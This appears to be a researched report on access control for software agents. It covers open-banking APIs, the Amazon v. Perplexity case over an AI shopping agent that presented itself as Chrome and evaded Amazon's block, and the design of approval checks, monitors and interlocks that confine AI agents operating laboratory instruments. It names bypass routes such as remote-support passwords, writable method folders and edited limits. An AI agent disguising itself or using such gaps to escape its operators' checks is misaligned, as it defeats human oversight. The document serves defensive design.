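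In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in 2023 that scraping with customers' passwords had fallen from about 80% of access attempts in 2019 to about 50% in 2022. No federal rule required this change, and banks and data companies had agreed on many of the replacement APIs between themselves. APIs can therefore replace much of the scraping without a legal requirement.

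In the EU, most of the evidence concerns the quality of the APIs. In 2020, the European Banking Authority listed obstacles such as making customers authenticate more than once or type in their account numbers. A customer who gives up halfway may never use the firm again, so a bank can technically comply and still discourage competitors. When the European Commission reviewed PSD2 in 2023, firms still complained about uneven quality, and banks complained that they had paid for the APIs but could not charge for basic access. A study for the Commission estimated the one-off cost of the APIs at about €2.2 billion.

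EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a successor, the Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025. The Commission's 2023 proposal would normally require a dedicated interface and end the duty to keep a permanent fallback. It also lists prohibited obstacles and would give customers a dashboard where they can see which firms have access and withdraw it, so they would no longer have to change a password to remove one app.

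The US rule is less settled. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that required banks to provide it through a free API. In August 2025 the agency began to reconsider parts of the rule, including who may act for a customer and whether banks may charge for access. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule during the reconsideration. By then, JPMorgan Chase had agreed to a contract under which Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, pays for access.

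### Amazon and the Comet browser

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that this works even if the website offers no API and has not given permission.

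In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity that its agent must identify itself and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do. According to the letter, Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

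Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Its argument has five steps:

1. Customer accounts are on Amazon's servers, and customers may use them only under Amazon's conditions.
2. Those conditions require AI agents to identify themselves.
3. Comet's agent presented itself as Google's Chrome browser, and Perplexity kept it running after Amazon had told the company to stop.
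4. Perplexity's servers direct the agent, so Perplexity itself is entering the accounts.
5. A customer cannot give permission on Amazon's behalf, so Perplexity's access is unauthorized.

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that sent promotional messages through Facebook with users' permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the company liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

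Perplexity drew the opposite conclusion:

1. Under the Act, "access" means getting into a computer system.
2. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots from that computer.
3. The agent is software with no intent apart from what the customer directs it to do.
4. The customer is therefore the one who enters the account, just as when Apple's Safari browser fills in an address at checkout.
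5. The customer already has permission to use the account, so Perplexity does not need its own.

The main disagreement is over who enters the account. If Perplexity does, a court has to decide whether a customer can let in a company that Amazon has refused. If only the customer does, Perplexity needs no permission under this law.

Educated Guesswork argues that a browser should serve its user, and that a shopper who chooses Comet has decided against Amazon's layout, including its paid product placements. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app deals with the restaurant as a separate business, while Comet works in the customer's existing account.

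Perplexity's case for not identifying its agent is weaker. Browsers often imitate each other because websites may treat an unfamiliar one worse, and even Chrome's identification text includes the names of two older rivals. This could explain why Comet presented itself as Chrome at first, but not why Perplexity kept the agent hidden after Amazon asked for disclosure. The more likely reason is that Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself.

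### The rulings so far

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An agent's access could therefore be illegal even if the user had agreed to it, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17.

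On August 4, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* that the Act punishes a person who gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The customer uses it to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question of access, because the court in that case had assumed it without discussion.

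The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act, which is mainly a criminal law, might make a shopper who used Comet guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak as well. Amazon's expert described only one security risk involving a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the evidence so far, so the ruling does not establish that a customer's consent overrides a website's refusal. They left open whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

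In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity could still lose on other grounds. Commenting on the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon might now sue the users. He worried that people risk breaking a contract during ordinary browsing if every website can set binding conditions, but that if none can, a website has little legal help against software it has clearly refused.

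Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on September 21. Amazon had also just begun to block Meta's Muse, and its warning to shoppers cited the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that the agent cannot see passwords.

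The August ruling may not protect Muse. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but Muse can run on Meta's servers. In that case Meta's computers contact Amazon directly, so Meta would lack one of the main facts in Perplexity's favor.

Under PSD2, a payment firm must identify itself, and the bank must normally give it access. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants to be free to refuse them, so a company whose agent complies may lose access. A rule that protected identified agents from arbitrary refusal would give developers less reason to hide them.

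### What an instrument maker can check

An instrument maker has much less control over its program than a bank or Amazon has over a website:

| | EU bank | Amazon | Maker of a program on a lab's PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where requests arrive | The bank's server | Amazon's server | The laboratory's PC |
| What can identify the software | A certificate | The agent's own statement, or patterns in its traffic | A mark on some simulated input |
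| How soon a new check takes effect | When the bank changes its server | When Amazon changes its server | When the laboratory installs an update |

Amazon says it could not keep Comet out for long, even though it runs its own servers. A company whose instrument software runs on an offline PC may never learn that a script is operating the software.

The maker could forbid simulated input in the software license, but it would find most violations only by accident, such as when a technician mentioned a script in a support call. It could then refuse support or reject a warranty claim for a broken microscope tip, though it might have to prove that the script broke the tip. Suing a customer over a script that exports results would be expensive and bad for sales. The anti-hacking law that didn't help Amazon would probably help the maker even less, because the laboratory owns the PC.

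The license would need an exception for accessibility tools. If the maker sells its own automation package, critics could also object that the ban mainly protects the maker from competition, the argument that defeated the German banks' terms.

An instrument maker could control access as a bank does by moving the control program to its own server and requiring a login. The server could check the certificate of any software that connects and refuse individual operations. However, a failure of the server or the network connection could interrupt a run. Many laboratories also keep their instrument PCs off the network and could not accept this arrangement.

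### Supplying an API, and paying for it

An API would give a laboratory a reason to stop simulating clicks, and a place to check each request. The banks' experience suggests that the API has to be about as complete and reliable as the GUI. For example, if the maker of the self-driving laboratory's plate reader had blocked simulated input, the reader's partial API would have left software with no documented way to set the wavelength.

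PSD2's fallback is harder to copy in instrument software. When a bank's API fails, a firm can use the customer pages and still identify itself to the bank's server. An instrument program that accepts simulated clicks when its API is down cannot reliably identify who sent them, so an agent the API had refused could wait for a failure and click the button instead. Without a fallback, the technician would have to operate the instrument by hand until the API worked again.

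An instrument maker can start small, as Sony did with its gate tool for the cell sorter. Commands to load a method, start, stop, read the status and export would cover much of what laboratories script. But a laboratory could not block simulated clicks until the API covered the other steps it scripts.

The law could also require an interface, though existing law mainly covers data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, and it probably covers many lab instruments. A laboratory might use the Act to obtain readings without scraping them from the screen, but the Act does not require the maker to provide a command that starts a measurement.

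In the United Kingdom, the competition authority made the nine largest banks fund a common API standard, and those banks could spread the cost over millions of customers. Instrument makers sell far fewer units, so each unit would have to cover more of the cost. As an invented example, if an API cost $300,000 to write, test and document, a maker with 3,000 instruments of that model in use would have to recover $100 per instrument, while a maker with 50 would have to recover $6,000. Maintenance would add to these figures for as long as laboratories use the instrument.

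Large buyers can push part of this cost onto makers by refusing to buy instruments without open connections, as several drug companies have said they will. A maker can include the cost of adding these connections in the price of a new model, but it has little to gain from adding them to an old one and may prefer to sell a replacement.

A rule that banned simulated input before an API existed would therefore harm the owners of old instruments most. Carvalho's laboratory, for example, could not have used AutoIt to pair its manual water analyzer with an old autosampler. It would have had to load hundreds of samples by hand or buy another analyzer.

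## An AI agent that can reach the instrument only through approved requests

If an instrument accepts commands from other software, a laboratory can require an AI agent to send every command through the laboratory's own checks. A team at the University of Toronto has done this with a liquid chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer, the kind of instrument that MUSCLE optimized. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published by Yimeng Liu and colleagues on November 20, 2026, describes an agent that chooses which sample to measure next and interprets the result. The agent submits each request to ordinary software, which uses fixed rules to decide whether to pass it on. The agent never operates the manufacturer's control program.

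The design relies on software that can command the instrument. The Toronto group had written its own, a Python framework called MoSeS, which runs alongside the manufacturer's program on the instrument PC and can start measurements one sample at a time. A laboratory without such a framework would have to write a substitute that uses simulated clicks.

### One approval for a whole campaign

A campaign is a series of measurements with one goal. The agent drafts the campaign's limits, and the project's chat room shows them on a card: the goal, the wells the agent may measure, the method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. The plan stays a draft if the researcher presses Deny. If they press Approve, the agent can work to the end of the campaign without asking again, and the software checks every submission against the approved limits.

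A method is a complete set of instrument settings, including the flow rate and how the solvent mixture changes during a run. Once the researcher has approved a method, the agent can't adjust its settings individually. It therefore can't combine a high flow rate with a cold column, as it could if each setting only had to stay within its own range.

Each room also has an execution switch, which the researcher must turn on before the agent can submit runs by itself. Turning it off takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. An emergency stop overrides both the switch and the approval. It blocks new submissions and keeps finished measurements from waking the agent until a person releases the stop, but an injection already under way still runs to completion.

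The room logs every request with its inputs and result, and the agent cannot alter this log. Database entries identify both the room's owner and the agent.

### One request through four checks

Suppose the agent wants to measure the sample in well E4. A simplified request, with an invented method name, might look like this:

```
submit_well   well: E4   method: dye_7min   volume: 0.2 µL
```

Four checks follow, in this order:

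1. The agent process, on the laboratory's server, checks that the request is complete, the emergency stop is off and the request complies with the approved limits.
2. The database service checks that the sample exists and belongs to a project the room's owner may use. It then creates a measurement record marked "submitted", so every run has a record before it starts.
3. The device service, on the instrument PC, claims the instrument to keep other sessions from submitting at the same time. It also compares the method with its own approved list and checks the queue and the state of the instrument.
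4. The submission check reads the instrument's status straight away to find out whether the run failed to launch.

A refusal comes back as an error message with the reason, which the agent can use to correct the request.

The submission check grants no permission, but equipment needs a similar check. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had an agent write recipes for a machine that deposits thin films. Every command to change something returned success as soon as the control program accepted it, whether or not it was then carried out. The program accepted one wrongly formatted command and then silently discarded it, so the caller treated a power supply as on while it stayed off. Reading back the power supply's state would have exposed the error.

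### Twenty-eight wells

The Toronto team tried the system on a reaction that makes an organic dye. The plate had 28 wells: six oxidizing systems, each at four strengths, and four controls. The goal was to find the well with the most dye.

The instrument gave usable data for 26 wells. The agent flagged the other two, B2 and C4, as possible sample-transfer failures. Potassium permanganate at its highest strength produced the most dye, and the other five systems each produced less than a tenth as much. The team also analyzed the data with the manufacturer's software, which ranked the same well first. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye.

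The campaign used 20 injections. The agent had submitted another 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and these did not count toward the campaign's limit. A laboratory with a scarce sample would need a limit that covered both single injections and campaigns.

The researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. A background program watched for finished measurements and woke the agent when new data arrived.

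The agent made 465 calls to its tools in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes:

| Reason | Refusals | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Laboratory server |
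| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Instrument PC |
| The queue of 20 runs was full | 1 | Instrument PC |

Only the refusal at the execution switch clearly concerned the agent's authority. The agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had turned the switch on, then posted the request in the room for the researcher to review. Most of the other refusals prevented duplicates and collisions, which waste samples and instrument time. During the campaign, the checks never had to stop an unapproved method or an injection over the limit, because the agent attempted neither. The long unattended period is therefore evidence that the agent kept to its limits, but not that the checks would have stopped it from exceeding them.

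### Replaying the plate with fewer injections

The researcher had asked for every well, so the real campaign could not show whether the agent makes good choices when it can measure only some of them. To test this, the team ran the same Claude Opus 5 agent and submission checks with a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for each well the agent requested.

In 23 simulated campaigns, the agent never found the best well with one or two injections. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four injections, and in every campaign with eight or more. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

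The size of the limit also seemed to change how the agent searched. When it was allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. This was a single campaign, but it suggests that a generous limit can waste instrument time even if the agent never exceeds it.

The team acknowledges that it tested one reaction, one instrument and one model. People prepared the plate by hand. The team compared the agent with random choice, which is a weak baseline, but not with a fixed schedule or a conventional optimization program. Either of those could also exploit the plate's regular layout. Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign. The checks don't assess whether a proposed experiment is chemically hazardous.

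### A limit changed outside the approval process

The researcher approved the campaign with a limit of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record. The checks then enforced the limit of 30 as if the researcher had approved it on the card.

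This caused no harm. The researcher was entitled to approve 30 injections, and the campaign used only 20. The next injection would have been another attempt at B2, which the device service refused because someone was operating the instrument directly in the maker's software. But the checks rely on whatever number the record contains, so a mistyped 300 or a change by a faulty program could have had the same effect as an approval.

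The system therefore does not meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, which must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to verify. The change to the limit shows that the record is not tamper-proof. The device service also checks only methods, the queue and the instrument's state, and leaves the agent process to check the number of injections itself. If a fault in that process let an extra injection through, the device service would probably accept it.

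The system is better at preventing bypass, at least by the agent, which has no designed route to the instrument except through these services. People at the instrument PC can still use the maker's software. The device service detected such use in the case of B2 and avoided a collision, but its claims are cooperative, so they restrict only programs that request one.

The system is also hard to verify completely, because its checks run on several computers and depend on two databases. The checks are still much easier to test than a language model, since the same request in the same state should always get the same answer.

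A stricter form of approval could have caught the changed limit. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose tying an operator's approval of a hazardous or irreversible action to one task and its exact parameters. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if any parameter changes, and the approval is valid only for that code. If the Toronto limits had worked this way, changing 20 to 30 would have voided the approval, and the agent would have had to wait for a new one. LAP is a design its developers have not yet implemented. The laboratory would also need a simple way to amend a campaign, or people would again look for a way around the approval.

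### A fixed list of commands

PUDA, the command-line system that Ren and colleagues designed for laboratory equipment, grants permission for single operations rather than whole campaigns. A small program called an edge service runs near each instrument and holds the reviewed commands for that instrument. PUDA generates the agent's list of commands from this program's code, leaving out any function the engineer has kept private. An agent may help write new commands between experiments, but it cannot change the code during one. It can use a new command only after someone has reviewed the command and restarted the service.

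Each of PUDA's commands performs one small action, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume, and the agent combines them into a protocol. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend larger commands, based on their experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility. An agent that needs an image should send one command with the locations and step size, and tested code should then move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector.

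Larger commands are usually safer to permit because the agent cannot change the order of the steps within them. With small commands, the sequence may drive a sample into a lens even if every step is within its allowed range. Ren and colleagues accept that PUDA cannot guarantee the safety of every command, and leave that to interlocks, range checks in the drivers, laboratory procedures and people.

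It also matters where the check runs. PUDA's command-line program validates a protocol before sending its commands over the network. If another program could send a message directly to the edge service, only a check in the edge service or the instrument would stop it. Du and colleagues recommend placing a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that makes settings read-only unless a workflow needs to change them. The rule applies to any agent, script or tool that connects through the gateway, and changing the agent's code cannot lift it.

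### Building a service that does the clicking

The Advanced Photon Source can use a gateway because its control system gives each setting a name on the network. A Windows program with no API has no equivalent. Anthropic's hardware standard does not yet cover such instruments by itself, so a laboratory has to write a driver that works through the GUI, as the Carnegie Mellon team did for its plate reader.

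A shared file is worth looking for before turning to simulated input. *NIMO* (2026) describes a liquid dispenser whose old Visual Basic program reads its settings from a file. The newer software writes that file, and the old program runs the dispenser without modification or simulated input. PhysKit, the system in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), also passes approved experiments to the laboratory's control program through files, so either program can crash and restart without losing a request.

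If the control program has no such feature, the laboratory can write a small service that runs on the instrument PC, accepts named requests and does the clicking. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) describes commercial software with a similar layer, in which a function for generating a report still runs the GUI underneath. *AutonoMS* works in much the same way, but its purpose is to automate the instrument. A laboratory that wants to restrict an agent must also make the service the only way in:

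- The agent runs on another computer and has no account on the instrument PC.
- The control program and the service share a Windows session under an account with no other purpose. An administrator blocks all other user programs from running there.
- The PC's firewall allows connections only to the service, and the service accepts them only from the computer that runs the laboratory's checks.
- The agent cannot edit the service, its list of requests or the instrument's method files.

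The service can then grant or refuse "sort this sample" as a single operation.

### Sorting one sample and saving one image

The Biohub's cell sorter is a good candidate because Wiener and colleagues already have a script that does the clicking. The service could offer a single request, here with an invented name and ranges:

```
sort_sample
  tube:   1 to 18
  well:   A1 to H12, each well once
  cells:  100 to 1,200
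  gate:   brightest 0.5% to 2%
```

Suppose the agent asks for 1,200 cells from tube 7, the brightest 1%, in well B7. The service would handle the request as follows:

1. It checks that all four values are present and within range.
2. It checks that the control program is the version the laboratory tested, that its window is in front and that no pop-up is open.
3. It names the sample, measures some cells, calculates the gate and enters it, as the existing script does.
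4. It reads the name, the gate and the number of cells back from the program before pressing Start.
5. It saves the request, a screenshot and the outcome.

PhysKit's gate rejects a request that omits a required setting, rather than filling in a default. This is a good rule for the sorter too, because otherwise the control program might use the previous sample's sorting gate.

The sample takes about 60 GUI interactions, but the laboratory has to define only one permission. The agent cannot request to delete data or change the laser settings because neither action is on the list of approved requests.

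On the electron microscope, saving an image and switching on the beam would be separate requests, although both end in a click at (412, 630). The laboratory could therefore let the agent save images but not switch on the beam. It could also set the tilt limit for each sample. The technician would enter the sample's height when loading it, and the service would calculate the largest safe tilt. Du and colleagues similarly recommend that the control layer block "forbidden combinations of instrument states".

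### Where the service can still fail

The service approves each request by name, then carries it out by clicking in the control program. If an update puts the beam switch where the Save button used to be, an approved request to save an image could switch on the beam. This would be much less likely if the service found the button by its label and refused to run with an untested version of the control program. The laboratory would then have to test the service again after every update, and the agent could not work until the test was done.

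Pop-ups are harder to plan for. The service can stop and alert a person, as the Biohub program does, but stopping may not leave the instrument in a safe state. On the film-deposition machine, a dialog box opened by a recipe could stay open after an abort and stall the shutdown until a person closed it. Even a normal shutdown took about 30 seconds, much longer than the abort command took to return. The service might be unable to close the same dialog box, so a person needs a way to stop the instrument without using its GUI.

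Other remote access to the PC can also undo the restriction. For example, if the instrument's maker has installed a remote support program, an agent that obtained the program's password could click anything on the screen. Shared folders are easier to overlook. An agent that can write to the folder of method files could change an approved method without changing its name. The service can guard against this by storing a hash of each file on approval and checking the file against it before every run.

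Because the session has to stay unlocked, anyone at the keyboard can bypass the service, and technicians will still want to use the sorter by hand. Du and colleagues recommend a lock that only one user or program can hold at a time. It should expire if the holder crashes, and an operator should be able to revoke it. A technician who starts clicking in the control program would not be using the lock. The laboratory could require technicians to pause the service first, which takes a few seconds each time and works only if they remember.

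Someone also has to choose the right ranges. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a common hardware driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that its safety labels are complete. The same applies to a service that a laboratory writes itself. If the programmer forgets that a lens sits lower on one microscope than on another, the service will keep approving movements that cause a collision.

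### Interlocks

An interlock in the instrument is the last barrier, and it applies even to a command that has got past every software check. A simple interlock comes closer to Anderson's standard than any of the services above, because an engineer can test all of it and nobody can bypass it from a keyboard.

The film-deposition machine has protections at two levels. A separate controller runs the vacuum system, and the Windows workstation can read the controller's state but cannot command it. A faulty agent on the workstation therefore cannot open a vacuum valve. Other limits are in the control program, on a path shared by the operator's panels and the agent's requests. A limit that blocks a panel button also blocks the equivalent request, and it should block a simulated click on that button too. These limits would not stop software that communicated directly with the hardware. Penkov and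 colleagues have not tested these protections against deliberate attack.

Interlocks can protect people as well as equipment. *The FLARE Facility* (2026) describes a plasma experiment that uses trapped keys, so that access to the experimental area depends on the state of the power sources. In a typical trapped-key system, a key comes out of its lock only when the power is off, and the power cannot come back on until someone returns the key. FLARE has several access keys, so each person entering can take one. Its designers chose not to provide an emergency key behind breakable glass, which someone could have used to override the sequence. Exit buttons let people out in one or two seconds.

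A laboratory can itself fit an old instrument with some interlocks, such as a pressure relief valve or a switch that cuts off a heater above a set temperature. Modifying a high-voltage supply or an X-ray source is work for the maker or a qualified engineer.

An interlock normally acts only when damage or injury is close, so everyday work needs tighter limits. PhysKit sets its ranges at levels the equipment can sustain, not at the absolute maximum. A permitted run can still produce a useless sample. The film-deposition machine's protections allowed the agent's first recipe for an X-ray mirror, but the layer spacing came out 20% off target, when the team's limit was 3%. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%.
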